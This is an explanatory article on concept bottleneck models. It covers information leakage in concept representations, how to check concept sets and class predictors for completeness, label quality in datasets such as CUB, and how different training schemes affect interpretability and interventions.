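# Concept bottleneck models: learning clean, interpretable concept representations

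## What a concept bottleneck model is and what makes a concept clean

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is a machine-learning model that reaches its answer in two steps. It first predicts a set of concepts, which are properties a person can name and label, such as "black wings", and then predicts the answer from those concepts alone. Researchers build these models, mostly for images, so that a user can read the concepts behind an answer and correct the wrong ones. However, the numbers that represent the concepts can also carry other information about the input, in which case the explanation a user reads leaves out part of what produced the answer.

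### The two stages

The model is y = f(g(x)), where the concept encoder g turns the input x into one value per concept and the class predictor f turns those values into the answer y. The usual test case is CUB, a collection of bird photographs. The answer is one of 200 species, and the concepts are usually 112 yes-or-no attributes.

Suppose the input is a photograph of a crow. The encoder outputs 112 numbers, perhaps 0.96 for "black wings" and 0.02 for "red belly". *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen et al., 2020) uses a single linear layer as the class predictor for CUB. For each species, the layer multiplies the 112 numbers by that species' weights and adds up the products. The model predicts the species with the highest total. To see why it predicted "crow", a user can look at the numbers and the weights.

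The design predates the name "concept bottleneck model". Kumar, Berg and colleagues (2009), in *Attribute and Simile Classifiers for Face Verification*, trained 65 classifiers for describable features of a face, such as eyeglasses or a moustache, and fed their outputs to a final classifier that decided whether two photographs showed the same person. Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling (2009), in *Learning to detect unseen object classes by between-class attribute transfer*, used attributes to recognise animals for which the system had no training images, only a description. Neural networks trained directly from input to answer soon overtook these systems in accuracy. Koh and colleagues revived the design with a simple method for adapting any network. They resize one of its layers to have one unit per concept and add a term to the training loss that pulls each unit towards its concept's label.

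The alternative is to train a network on the answers only and look for the concepts afterwards. *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (Lee, Lanza and Wermter, 2023) surveys these post-hoc methods. Network dissection compares the image regions that activate one unit with the regions that people have marked as, say, "head". A concept activation vector is the direction that separates the network's activations on images with, for example, stripes from its activations on images without them, and it is found by training a linear classifier. Probing also trains a classifier on the activations. The standing objection to probing, which Lee and colleagues report, is that the probe may find only a correlation, since a concept can be readable from the activations even if the network doesn't use it.

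Koh and colleagues also argue that even a probe that reads a concept perfectly offers no clear way to change that one concept inside the network and see how the answer changes. Their probes were also less accurate, with a linear probe on an ordinary network getting about 9% of the concept labels wrong on CUB, compared with about 3% for the CBMs.

In a CBM, the input can affect the answer only through the concept layer. Whether this is enough to avoid both objections depends on what information the numbers in that layer contain.

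### Forms of concept, and interventions

For a yes-or-no concept, the encoder normally computes an unbounded score, called a logit, that is positive when the concept seems present and negative when it seems absent. The model can pass this score to the class predictor unchanged, which is called a logit concept. It can also convert the score s to a probability with the sigmoid function, σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), which gives a soft concept, or round that probability to 0 or 1, which gives a hard concept. A score of +3 becomes 0.95 as a soft concept and 1 as a hard one. Some newer models use a vector of numbers for each concept.

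Papers differ somewhat in how they use the term "hard CBM". *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) reserves it for models that also train the encoder and the class predictor separately.

In an intervention, a person replaces a predicted concept with its true value at test time, and the model predicts the answer again. A radiologist might see that the "bone spur" the model reports on a knee x-ray is an artefact, set that concept to absent, and read the new diagnosis. Koh and colleagues simulated this on x-rays graded for arthritis on a scale from 0 to 3. Correcting two of the ten concepts cut the typical error (root mean square) from above 0.4 to about 0.3. An intervention only changes a value inside the model, so the concept need not cause the answer in the real world. Swelling does not cause arthritis, but correcting a wrong value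 for swelling can still improve the prediction.

When concepts are represented as logits, the replacement value has to be chosen by convention, because no finite logit corresponds to a probability of exactly 0 or 1. Koh and colleagues use the 5th percentile of a concept's logits on the training data for "absent" and the 95th percentile for "present".

### A small example

Take two concepts, c1 and c2, that behave like independent fair coin flips. The answer is y = c1 OR c2, so y is 1 unless both concepts are absent. Only c1 has labels; c2 is visible in the input, but nobody thought to annotate it. Now suppose that training has produced an encoder with the following outputs, where each row is equally likely:

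| c1 | c2 | y | Encoder's score for c1 | Same score as a probability | What the user reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −3 | 0.05 | c1 absent |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0.27 | c1 absent |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | +3 | 0.95 | c1 present |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | +3 | 0.95 | c1 present |

The sign of the score always predicts c1 correctly, so concept accuracy is 100%. The size of the score also reveals the class when c1 is absent. A class predictor that outputs 1 whenever the score is above −2 is therefore always right, while a predictor given only c1 can be at most 75% accurate, because y is equally likely to be 0 or 1 when c1 is absent.

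Suppose a user sees "c1 absent" on two inputs, and the model correctly answers 0 on one and 1 on the other. The explanation is the same for both, so it can't account for the difference. Showing the probabilities is in a way worse. This encoder is never wrong about c1, and a probability of 0.27 for c1 means that c2 is present, but a user would naturally read it as some doubt about c1.

Interventions also introduce errors. The 5th percentile of the scores is −3 and the 95th is +3. Suppose the user confirms that c1 is absent on an input from the second row. The concept prediction was already right, so the answer should not change. But the intervention moves the score from −1 to the 5th percentile, −3, and the answer flips from 1 to 0. If the user supplies the true value of c1 on every input, task accuracy falls from 100% to 75%.

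Parisini and colleagues observed this behavior in trained models, using a version of the example with the same OR rule but labels for both concepts. They compared a hard CBM with soft CBMs trained with different weights on concept errors. At the intermediate weight, the values for the first concept already varied with the second concept and with the answer, yet thresholding them at 0.5 gave essentially the same concept accuracy as the hard model. At the low weight, the values were distributed more like the answer than like the concept they were supposed to represent. So the problem can arise even when the labels cover everything the task needs, and concept accuracy may not reveal it.

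### Measuring information

To say how much extra information a score carries, researchers use two quantities from information theory. Entropy is the average uncertainty about a variable, in bits:

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a variable that always takes the same value has an entropy of 0. In the example, y is 1 three times out of four, so it is somewhat predictable, and its entropy H(y) is 0.81 bits.

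Mutual information is the amount by which learning one variable reduces the uncertainty about another:

I(Z; W) = H(Z) − H(Z | W)

Here H(Z | W) is the average uncertainty about Z that remains once W is known. The true concept c1 is present half the time, and y is then certain. When c1 is absent, one bit of uncertainty about y remains. The average is therefore H(y | c1) = 0.5 bits, so I(c1; y) = 0.81 − 0.5 = 0.31 bits. The encoder's score z1 determines y completely, so I(z1; y) = 0.81 bits, which is 0.5 bits more than the true concept provides.

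### What makes a concept clean

In *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) set two requirements for the representation of a concept: it should hold all the information about the concept, and nothing else. Statisticians call a representation that meets the first requirement sufficient, and one that meets both minimal sufficient. In the notation above, the first requirement means that I(zi; ci) is as large as possible. The second means that I(zi; x | ci) = 0, so once the true concept is known, the representation gives no further information about the input.

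The score in the example meets the first requirement because it determines c1 and therefore carries the full 1 bit. It fails the second by half a bit because it also separates −3 from −1 among inputs without c1. An encoder that output −3 for all inputs without c1 would be clean.

Ordinary training enforces only the first demand. The concept loss rewards a unit for predicting its concept but doesn't penalize it for encoding other information. Almudévar and colleagues point out that in the worst case a representation could encode the entire input and still satisfy the concept objective, so they deny that the standard model has a bottleneck at all. Their point is hard to dispute for soft and logit concepts. Each unit outputs a real number, so even a layer of 112 units can hold far more information than 112 yes-or-no answers.

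Leakage is information in a concept's representation that the true concept label does not contain. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, sets out the two forms that the literature distinguishes:

- **Task leakage** is extra information about the answer: I(zi; y) > I(ci; y).
- **Interconcept leakage** is extra information about another concept: I(zi; cj) > I(ci; cj).

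The comparison with the true labels matters because concepts are often related. If black wings and a black back usually go together, even a perfectly clean value for one carries a good deal of information about the other, and only information beyond that counts as leakage. The running example contains both forms of leakage. The coins are independent, so the true c1 carries no information about c2, but the score z1 carries half a bit. The same half bit leaks information about y. A builder would need labels for c2 to compute the interconcept part.

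Definitions of leakage differ in breadth. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) counts only information about the answer. *CBM-Bench* (2026), a guide to evaluating these models, describes leakage as predictive information beyond the intended concepts, and its leakage score also concerns the answer. Almudévar and colleagues include information irrelevant to the answer, such as an object's orientation when the task is to name its shape, and they found that standard CBMs retain some of this as well. The broad definition fits the second demand better, because even if irrelevant information may not harm current predictions, its presence means that changing the concept's value also changes something besides the concept.

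Researchers disagree about how harmful leakage is. Parisini and colleagues describe a model that recommends cancer treatment from concepts visible in a local biopsy, such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which those concepts don't capture, so training may encode that information in the value for tumour grade. A doctor who then corrects the grade changes the recommendation for reasons unrelated to grade. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that leakage can be harmful but argues that some of it is benign, and often necessary, when the concepts omit information the task needs.

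Formally, a concept set meets that last condition, and is called complete, when the input gives almost no further information about the answer once the concepts are known, I(y; x | c) ≈ 0. In the example, with c1 as the only labelled concept, this quantity is half a bit, the same amount that leaked. Any model that scores above 75% there must be using information about the answer beyond c1.

### The datasets

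A handful of datasets recur in this research, and they differ in where their concept labels come from.

- **CUB** has 11,788 photographs. Wah, Branson and colleagues (2011), in *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*, had crowdworkers label each one with 312 attributes. Koh and colleagues replaced these noisy labels with a majority vote per species and kept the 112 attributes present in at least ten species.
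- **AwA2** (Animals with Attributes 2) has 37,322 photographs of 50 kinds of animal. Xian and colleagues (2017), in *Zero-Shot Learning*, collected them from public web sources and kept the 85 attributes of the 2009 animal dataset.
- **Shapes3D** has 480,000 computer-generated images of simple solids. *Towards an Improved Metric for Evaluating Disentangled Representations* (2024) lists its six factors: the colours of floor, wall and object, and the object's size, shape and orientation. Every combination occurs exactly once.
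- **MPI3D** shows objects on the tip of a robot arm. It has seven factors, among them camera height and the arm's two angles, and 1,036,800 combinations, by the count in *A Compressive-Expressive Communication Framework for Compositional Representations* (2025).
- **CIFAR-10** is a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, without concept labels of its own. Almudévar and colleagues use 64 of 143 attributes that earlier researchers had obtained from the language model GPT-3.

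The two synthetic sets are convenient for studying leakage because every factor is known. A researcher can leave one factor unlabelled, train the model, and check whether the concept values still encode it.

In CUB and AwA2, as *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) notes, all images of a class share the same concept labels, so an image's "true concepts" are those assigned to its class. If most crows in the data have black wings, every crow gets the label "black wings", including one whose wings are out of view. Koh and colleagues acknowledge that the labels can also be wrong for birds whose appearance varies with sex or age. An encoder could therefore score well on CUB's concepts by recognising the species and reproducing its list of attributes, without detecting the wings.

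## Checking the concepts and the class predictor before training

Before training an encoder, a builder can estimate the highest task accuracy that the true concepts alone allow. The builder trains a class predictor on the true concept labels and measures its task accuracy on held-out examples. This requires only labels, not images. Parisini and colleagues recommend trying several predictors, from a linear one to more flexible ones. The best accuracy among them is the estimate.

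With only a few yes-or-no concepts, the ceiling follows from the frequencies. For each combination of concept values c, the best guess is the most common answer, so

ceiling = Σ p(c) · max_y p(y | c)

In the running example, with c1 as the only labelled concept, this gives 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75.

The leaky encoder in that example allowed 100% accuracy, 25 points above the ceiling. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) defines leakage as this surplus. A surplus shows that the model uses more than the true concepts, but a model without one may still leak. When both c1 and c2 have labels, the ceiling is 100%, so no model can exceed it, but Parisini and colleagues found leakage in that setting too.

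It also helps to train an ordinary network to predict the answer directly from the input. If its accuracy is also no higher than 75%, the input may not contain enough information to determine the answer, and the concept set could be complete even though it limits accuracy to 75%.

### Missing concepts or too simple a predictor

A linear predictor may score low because the concepts lack information about the answer, or because the predictor is too simple to use the information they contain. It gives each concept a fixed weight, so the effect of one concept can't depend on another. Suppose that c1 and c2 both have labels, but the answer is now 1 only when exactly one of them is present (exclusive or, XOR). The best set of weights gets three of the four combinations right, which is again 75%. A small neural network or a decision tree can get all four right.

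| Rule for y | Labelled concepts | Best linear predictor | Best predictor of any kind | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | c1 | 75% | 75% | incomplete concept set |
| OR | c1, c2 | 100% | 100% | none |
| XOR | c1, c2 | 75% | 100% | class predictor too simple |

If flexible predictors do much better than the linear one, the linear predictor is misspecified, meaning it cannot represent the true relation. If they all fall short by about the same amount, the concept set is more likely at fault, though a flexible predictor can also do badly because of too little data or poor training.

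A misspecified class predictor can go unnoticed if only ordinary accuracy is checked. When Koh and colleagues replaced the three-layer class predictor in their x-ray model with a linear one, accuracy before intervention stayed about the same, but interventions helped less. They could not explain why. Once a user has corrected every concept, the class predictor receives only true concept labels, so its accuracy is then the same as in the ceiling test. A plausible explanation is therefore that the linear predictor has a lower ceiling.

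### Why the encoder compensates

Training the encoder and the class predictor together minimises the task loss plus λ times the concept loss, where λ is the concept weight. If either fault is present, extra information in the concept values can lower this total.

In the incomplete case, a clean encoder outputs −3 whenever c1 is absent. The class predictor can then do no better than a probability of one half on those inputs. If both losses are measured as −ln of the probability that the model gives to the correct value, the class loss is ln 2 = 0.69 on that half of the data, or 0.35 on average over all the data. Suppose the encoder instead outputs −1 when c1 is absent and c2 is present. The concept loss on those inputs rises from 0.05 to 0.31, but they are a quarter of the data, so the average rises by 0.07. The class predictor can now distinguish inputs with c2 from those without it and bring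 its own loss close to zero. The total loss therefore falls for any λ below about 5.

A smaller shift in the score, from −3 to −2.5, adds less than 0.01 to the average concept loss. It lowers the total loss for any λ up to about 45, provided that the class predictor's weights are large enough to separate such close values. A higher concept weight can therefore reduce the leakage without eliminating it.

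In the XOR case, the encoder can do the part of the calculation that the linear predictor cannot. Suppose it outputs these scores:

| Concepts present | Score for c1 | Score for c2 | Sum | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | −3 | −3 | −6 | 0 |
| c1 only | +6 | −1 | 5 | 1 |
| c2 only | −1 | +6 | 5 | 1 |
| both | +1 | +1 | 2 | 0 |

Every sign is correct, so concept accuracy is 100%. A linear predictor that adds the two scores and outputs 1 when the sum is above 3.5 is always right. But the score for c1 now also reveals c2, so there is interconcept leakage even though the concept set is complete.

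### Experiments on both faults

Parisini and colleagues produced each fault on purpose. For the first, they removed concepts from five datasets and measured the ceiling before and after:

| Dataset | Concepts kept | Ceiling, all concepts | Ceiling, reduced set |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabularToy | 2 of 3 | 1.000 | 0.786 |
| dSprites | 3 of 5 | 1.000 | 0.749 |
| 3dshapes (Shapes3D) | 4 of 6 | 1.000 | 0.655 |
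| CUB | 22 of 112 | 1.000 | 0.836 |
| HAM10K | 10 of 18 | 0.999 | 0.840 |

TabularToy is a synthetic table of numbers, dSprites contains drawings of simple flat shapes, and HAM10K contains photographs of skin lesions to classify as benign or malignant. In TabularToy, the label is 1 when at least two of the three concepts are present. If the third concept is removed, the other two still determine the label whenever they agree, which happens on about 58% of inputs. On the other 42%, the label depends on the missing concept, so the predictor is right half the time, and its overall accuracy is about 79%.

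They then trained soft CBMs on the full and reduced sets at low, intermediate and high concept weights, which gave 15 comparisons. They scored task leakage and interconcept leakage separately, and counted leakage as higher only if at least one score clearly rose and the other did not fall. Leakage was higher with the reduced set in 14 of the 15 comparisons. At low concept weights, the models with missing concepts were about as accurate as those with the full set, so leaked information had replaced nearly everything removed. At high weights, task accuracy dropped.

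For the second fault, they kept all the concepts and a linear class predictor but added products of concepts to the rule that determines the answer. The linear predictor's score on true concepts fell from 1.000 to 0.687 on TabularToy, 0.807 on dSprites and 0.859 on 3dshapes. Leakage rose in 7 of 9 comparisons, and a high concept weight was generally not enough to prevent it.

The evidence here is weaker. It all comes from synthetic data, because a linear predictor is already almost perfect on CUB and HAM10K. The TabularToy result is also puzzling. As printed, the new rule makes the answer 1 when c1 + c2 + c3 − c1c2 ≥ 2, which requires c3 and at least one of c1 and c2. A linear predictor can represent this rule exactly as c1 + c2 + 2c3 ≥ 3, so non-linearity can't explain the score of 0.687. Without the three TabularToy comparisons, at least four of the remaining six still show more leakage.

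A concept set can also be incomplete without anyone removing concepts. In *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*, Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023) replaced every predicted concept with its true value. Task error fell to 0% on CUB but stayed near 29% on SkinCon, a set of skin-disease images with concepts labelled by domain experts. Almudévar and colleagues consider incompleteness typical of real tasks.

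It can also undermine interventions. Espinosa Zarlenga tested models that allow leakage, using a reduced and a full version of CUB. Some models that had stopped benefiting from corrections on the reduced version did benefit on the full version, though less than a model without leakage.

### Label quality

Wrong concept labels also lower the best possible accuracy. Suppose c1 and c2 both have labels in the OR example, but annotators get each label wrong 10% of the time, independently. The best possible accuracy then falls from 100% to 90.5%. A more flexible predictor can't raise it, so wrong labels look just like a missing concept.

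Majority voting can also make an incomplete set of concepts look complete. In the OR example, c1 is present in two of the three equally common cases with y = 1, and never when y = 0. A vote within each class therefore marks c1 as present on every input with y = 1, including those where it is absent. This makes the label for c1 identical to y, so the accuracy ceiling rises from 75% to 100% even though c2 is still missing.

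CUB shows the same effect on a larger scale. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, ran the ceiling test on the original labels for each photograph. They tried a linear predictor, a two-layer neural network and boosted decision trees, and the best reached 37.5%. Parisini and colleagues measured a ceiling of 100% with majority-voted labels for the same 112 concepts. All images of a species share the same voted values, so a predictor can use those values as a code for the species. This probably also explains why 22 concepts were enough to reach 83.6%.

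The 37.5% is only an approximate limit, because a single crowdworker labelled each image and an encoder may detect differences of degree that a yes-or-no label can't record. Saralajew and colleagues treat it as the centre of a rough band. Still, a perfect score on voted labels is poor evidence that the attributes visible in a photograph determine the species.

The two sets of labels agree on only about 82% of image–concept pairs, and on 84% of those where the annotator was certain. Saralajew and colleagues attribute the disagreement to hidden body parts, variation within a species, and annotators' mistakes, such as marking tail attributes when only the head is in view.

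An encoder whose outputs exactly matched what the annotators saw would thus score about 82% on the voted labels. CBMs score about 97%, which suggests that they partly infer the attributes from the species. To find which parts of the image the concept scores relied on, Saralajew and colleagues built a model that computes each score from a small patch. When they trained it on voted labels, the highest-scoring patch was near the right body part for 80% of head concepts but only 18% of body concepts. The model was often using the head to predict the colour of the body. With per-image labels, the figures were 59% for head concepts and 46% for body concepts.

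Voting also affects unusual members of a class. Most black terns in CUB have black underparts, but some have white ones. Shin and colleagues found that a model trained on voted labels tends to recognise these unusual birds as black terns only if it wrongly predicts black underparts, so a user who corrects that concept can make the class prediction wrong.

Another problem is that intervention experiments commonly set concepts that are not visible in an image to 0, which treats them as absent. When Shin and colleagues did this on CUB images for which the model had predicted every concept correctly, the task error rose to more than seven times its original level.

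*An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models* (Park, Mun and colleagues, 2025) measures how noisy labels affect a trained model by flipping concept labels at random. Flipping 10% of them lowered task accuracy on CUB by 16.6 points. At 40%, task accuracy fell from 74.3% to 4.0%, while concept accuracy fell only from 96.5% to 85.4%. About 23% of the concepts lost more accuracy than average, and for nearly every species these included the concepts that mattered most for the answer. Even with all concepts corrected at test time, the model trained with 40% noise reached only 53.1% task accuracy, compared with 99.8% for the model trained on clean labels. Noise had less effect on AwA2, where task accuracy fell 9.4 points at 30% noise, compared with 51 points on CUB. These figures are only a rough guide to the harm from ordinary mistakes, because real annotators don't make errors at random but confuse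 similar attributes, such as a red belly and a reddish-brown one.

### What to do when the check fails

If the linear predictor is the only problem, the builder can replace it with another that people can still read. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) lists decision trees and generalised additive models, which learn a separate curve for each concept and add up the results. For yes-or-no concepts only the tree helps, because each curve has just two points and a straight line fits them equally well. The builder can also keep the linear predictor and add the product c1c2 as an input, since XOR equals c1 + c2 − 2c1c2.

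If no predictor is accurate enough, the builder can compare examples that have the same concept labels but different answers. In the OR example, these are the inputs without c1, and comparing them would point to c2. The builder can then label the missing concept or add concepts that a language model proposes.

Sometimes changing the task is easier. In the x-ray data that Koh and colleagues used, radiologists had assessed most of the concepts only for patients with at least grade 2 arthritis in one knee. For all other patients, these concepts were set to absent, so they could not separate most grade 0 x-rays from grade 1 x-rays. Koh and colleagues therefore merged the two grades.

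Parisini and colleagues conclude that if no further concepts are available, the task does not suit a concept-based approach with that dataset. A builder who goes ahead anyway can use hard concepts and accept the limit on accuracy, or add a residual channel for the missing information.

If the labels are at fault, several annotators per image and a separate "not visible" option address the causes directly. Changing the training method recovers less of the lost accuracy. Park and colleagues tried sharpness-aware minimisation, which favours weights where small changes barely affect the loss. With 20% of CUB's concept labels flipped, it raised task accuracy from 50.4% to 54.2%, about 20 points below the same model with clean labels and ordinary training.

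## Training the concept layer from labels

Koh and colleagues described three ways to train a CBM on inputs that have labels for both the concepts and the answer. The three ways differ in whether the class predictor learns from true or predicted concepts, and in whether errors in the answer can change the concept encoder.

### Independent, sequential and joint training

Let L_C be the concept loss and L_Y the task loss. All sums run over the training examples.

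Independent training fits the encoder g and the class predictor f separately. The encoder minimises Σ L_C(g(x), c), and the class predictor minimises Σ L_Y(f(c), y). The class predictor therefore learns from true concept labels and receives the encoder's outputs only at test time.

Sequential training freezes the same encoder, g, and trains the class predictor, f, on the encoder's outputs for the training inputs by minimising Σ L_Y(f(g(x)), y) over f.

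Joint training adjusts both parts at once to minimise

Σ [L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ L_C(g(x), c)]

| Scheme | Class predictor learns from | Class predictor receives at test time | Losses that change the encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | true concepts | predicted concepts | concept loss |
| Sequential | predicted concepts | predicted concepts | concept loss |
| Joint | predicted concepts | predicted concepts | concept loss and task loss |

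The last column depends on where the gradients flow. The gradient of a loss with respect to a concept score is the rate at which the loss changes as the score rises, and each training step moves the score in the direction that lowers the loss.

In the running example, suppose a clean encoder outputs a score z = −3 whenever c1 is absent, and the class predictor gives y = 1 the probability σ(z + 3). Without c1, that probability is one half. If c2 is present, y = 1, so the task loss has a gradient of 0.5 − 1 = −0.5 and pushes the score up. The concept loss, weighted by λ, has a gradient of λσ(−3) ≈ 0.05λ and pushes it down. At λ = 1, the upward push is about ten times stronger. If c2 is absent, y = 0 and both losses push the score down. The scores with and without c2 therefore start out equal and move apart, and the difference between them encodes c2.

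A larger λ slows this but doesn't stop it. At λ = 20 both scores fall, but the score for inputs without c2 falls about three times as fast. In independent and sequential training, the task loss doesn't affect the encoder, so it can't make the scores diverge.

There are still reasons to let answer errors reach the encoder. In *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez (2026) point out that strict training on noisy labels copies the annotators' errors into the concepts, and that a concept such as "large" or "damaged" may mean different things in different tasks.

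Some models mix the schemes. *What Truly Grounds a Concept?* (2026) describes one that is trained jointly, after which the encoder is frozen and a linear class predictor is refitted. Refitting can't remove anything the task loss has already put into the encoder. Another technique, RandInt, randomly replaces predicted concepts with true ones during training, so the class predictor learns to handle both. Espinosa Zarlenga uses it with a probability of 0.25 or 0.5 per concept, depending on the model.

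### Leakage without joint training

Sequential training doesn't show the encoder the class labels, but soft concepts can still leak information about them. Suppose an encoder trained only on c1 outputs −3 for inputs with neither concept and −2.5 for inputs with c2 alone, because c2 makes an image look slightly more like one with c1. Training didn't reward the encoder for this difference, but the class predictor can still learn to use a threshold at −2.75 to distinguish these two cases without error.

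Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, used handwritten digits to test whether predicted concept probabilities carry information that the concept labels don't. They removed every four and five from the data and trained an encoder on two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five". Both labels were "absent" for every image, so they contained no information. A class predictor trained on the encoder's probabilities still distinguished odd digits from even ones with 69% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Their explanation is that a concept's probability depends on how far the input lies from the encoder's decision boundary, so it also reveals roughly where the input lies among the data.

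A second experiment used points in a plane, each belonging to one of three concepts. A class predictor given the true concepts was 74.5% accurate. When it was instead trained sequentially on the encoder's unbounded scores, its accuracy was 95.9%, close to the 99.3% of a network that used the two coordinates directly. The encoder identified the right concept only 87% of the time, so more accurate concepts can't explain the improvement.

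Leakage also grows with the number of concepts. Mahinpei and colleagues created meaningless concepts by randomly dividing the space of pixel values, and again predicted whether a digit was even. With one such concept, soft values gave 3.4 points more accuracy than hard ones. With 100, the advantage was 14.1 points, and soft values reached 92.4% accuracy.

Given these results, *Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) goes too far in calling strictly sequential training a "zero-leakage protocol" on the grounds that no gradient from the task loss reaches the concepts. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) more cautiously treats sequential training as a compromise that mitigates leakage.

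In independent training, the class predictor trains only on zeros and ones, so it can't learn a threshold between −3 and −2.5. Espinosa Zarlenga therefore uses an independently trained CBM with soft concepts as the baseline for minimal leakage. The drawback is that the class predictor's inputs differ between training and use, so it can't learn to rely less on two concepts that the encoder often confuses, as a sequentially trained predictor can.

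The effect of the mismatch varies. *Explainable Visual Anomaly Detection via Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) reports similar results for joint and independent training on images of defective products. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) says that independent training with hard concepts lowers accuracy because the two parts can't adapt to each other.

### The founding experiment

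Koh and colleagues compared the three schemes on CUB and on their arthritis task, which has 36,369 knee x-rays. They adapted pretrained image networks as encoders, using ResNet-18 for the x-rays and the larger Inception-v3 for CUB. For joint training, they chose the λ that gave the best task accuracy on validation data while keeping concept accuracy high. The "standard" model had the same architecture but no concept loss.

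| Model | X-ray grade, typical error | X-ray concepts, typical error | CUB species, errors | CUB concepts, errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 0.529 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 0.527 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 0.543 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Standard | 0.441 | – | 17.5% | – |

On the x-rays, all three CBMs did at least as well as the standard model, and the sequential one needed about a quarter of the training data to match it. On CUB, joint training closed most of the gap to the standard model. Koh and colleagues concluded that these tasks involved no real trade-off between task accuracy and concept accuracy.

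They also sketched a theory of when a bottleneck helps. Suppose the concepts are noisy linear functions of an input with d dimensions, and the answer is a noisy linear function of k concepts. With enough data, the excess error of an independent CBM, divided by that of a standard model, is at most

((k/d)·σ_Y² + σ_C²) / (σ_Y² + σ_C²)

where σ_Y² and σ_C² are the variances of the noise in the answer and in the concepts. With 10 concepts, 1,000 input dimensions and concept noise a tenth as large as answer noise, the ratio is at most 0.1. However, this assumes that the concepts contain everything the input says about the answer.

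Koh and colleagues also tested the models on bird photographs with changed backgrounds. During training, each species appeared in front of its own kind of scenery, and at test time the pairings were shuffled. The standard model misidentified the species in 62.7% of the photographs, and the CBMs did so in 48% to 50%. Many species share each concept, so the background is a less useful clue to a concept than to a species.

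Interventions produced a different ranking. On the x-rays, the independent model was slightly worse than the others without corrections but best once all ten concepts were set to their true values. This is expected, because only its class predictor had been trained on true values. Interventions also helped the independent model most on CUB, but that comparison is less clear-cut because the sequential and joint models passed logits to their class predictors, while the independent model's class predictor had been trained on zeros and ones.

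Later work was less favourable to joint training. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) retrained the x-ray models with one concept at a time, using the same λ. They compared each model with an "oracle", a class predictor given the true value of that concept.

| Model | Typical error with one concept (range over the ten) | With all ten concepts |
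|---|---|---|
| Joint | 0.44–0.50 | 0.42 |
| Sequential | 0.56–0.76 | 0.42 |
| Independent | 0.58–0.79 | 0.44 |
| Oracle | 0.59–0.80 | 0.16 |

The joint model did nearly as well with one concept as with ten, almost regardless of which concept it was, so most of its accuracy must have come from information beyond the concept. Margeloiu and colleagues describe the sequential and independent models as similar to the oracle. That is broadly right, but the sequential model matched or beat the oracle on all ten concepts, which would fit a small amount of leakage.

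On CUB they also compared how much each concept influenced the answer in the different models. The pattern of influence in the sequential model explained 47% of the variation in the oracle's pattern, compared with 24% for the joint model. They suggest that independent training may be the only scheme that achieves what CBMs are meant to achieve. But even in their independent model, where the encoder is trained without the answer, the concept "wing pattern" depended on pixels from the whole bird rather than just the wing.

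The method of choosing λ probably contributed to the original result. Leakage can raise task accuracy with little effect on concept accuracy, so choosing the λ that gives the best task accuracy while keeping concept accuracy high tends to select models that leak.

### The concept weight

Parisini and colleagues trained models over a range of concept weights and measured leakage at each one. Leakage fell as the weight rose, then levelled off above zero. Above a weight of about 10, training deteriorated. The usable range for each kind of model therefore runs from the weight where leakage stops falling to the weight where training starts to deteriorate.

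Weights at the lower end of that range can be risky. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez trained joint models to sort images of coloured shapes into five classes, using ten concepts for shape, colour, size and position. They trained five models at each weight, then paired one model's class predictor with another's encoder. If both encoders represent the concepts as intended, the swap should make little difference.

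| λ | Task accuracy, own encoder | Task accuracy, another model's encoder | Task accuracy, true concepts | Concept accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99.6% | 20.5% | 23.3% | 51.6% |
| 0.1 | 100% | 26.1% | 33.8% | 56.6% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98.5% |

At λ = 0.01, concept predictions were little better than chance, yet task accuracy was almost perfect. Each encoder and its class predictor had in effect learned a code that other pairs did not share. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez also trained one encoder with five class predictors at once, giving each predictor a random selection of the concepts. At λ = 0.1, this raised accuracy after a swap from 26% to 49%, a much smaller gain than raising λ to 1 produced.

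On CUB at λ = 1, swapping encoders lowered performance by only half a point. This is weaker evidence of clean concepts than it seems, because the encoders would also be interchangeable if they all inferred hidden attributes from the species, as the majority-voted labels encourage, instead of detecting them.

A low weight can also hide an incomplete concept set. Mahinpei and colleagues trained joint models on a task with the same rule as TabularToy, again with one of the three concepts unlabelled. Task accuracy exceeded 90% at every weight from 0.001 to 0.1, while a class predictor given the true concepts reached 75%.

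Values of λ can't be compared directly between papers, because the concept loss may be a sum or an average. Koh and colleagues sum the losses of all concepts, so their λ of 0.01 on CUB, which has 112 concepts, is equivalent to a weight of about 1.1 on the average concept loss. On the x-ray task, which has ten concepts, the same λ is equivalent to a weight of only 0.1. These two weights are only roughly comparable, because the tasks use different loss functions. Koh and colleagues used the x-ray model with this λ as a control, and replacing its predicted concepts with the true ones slightly increased its error.

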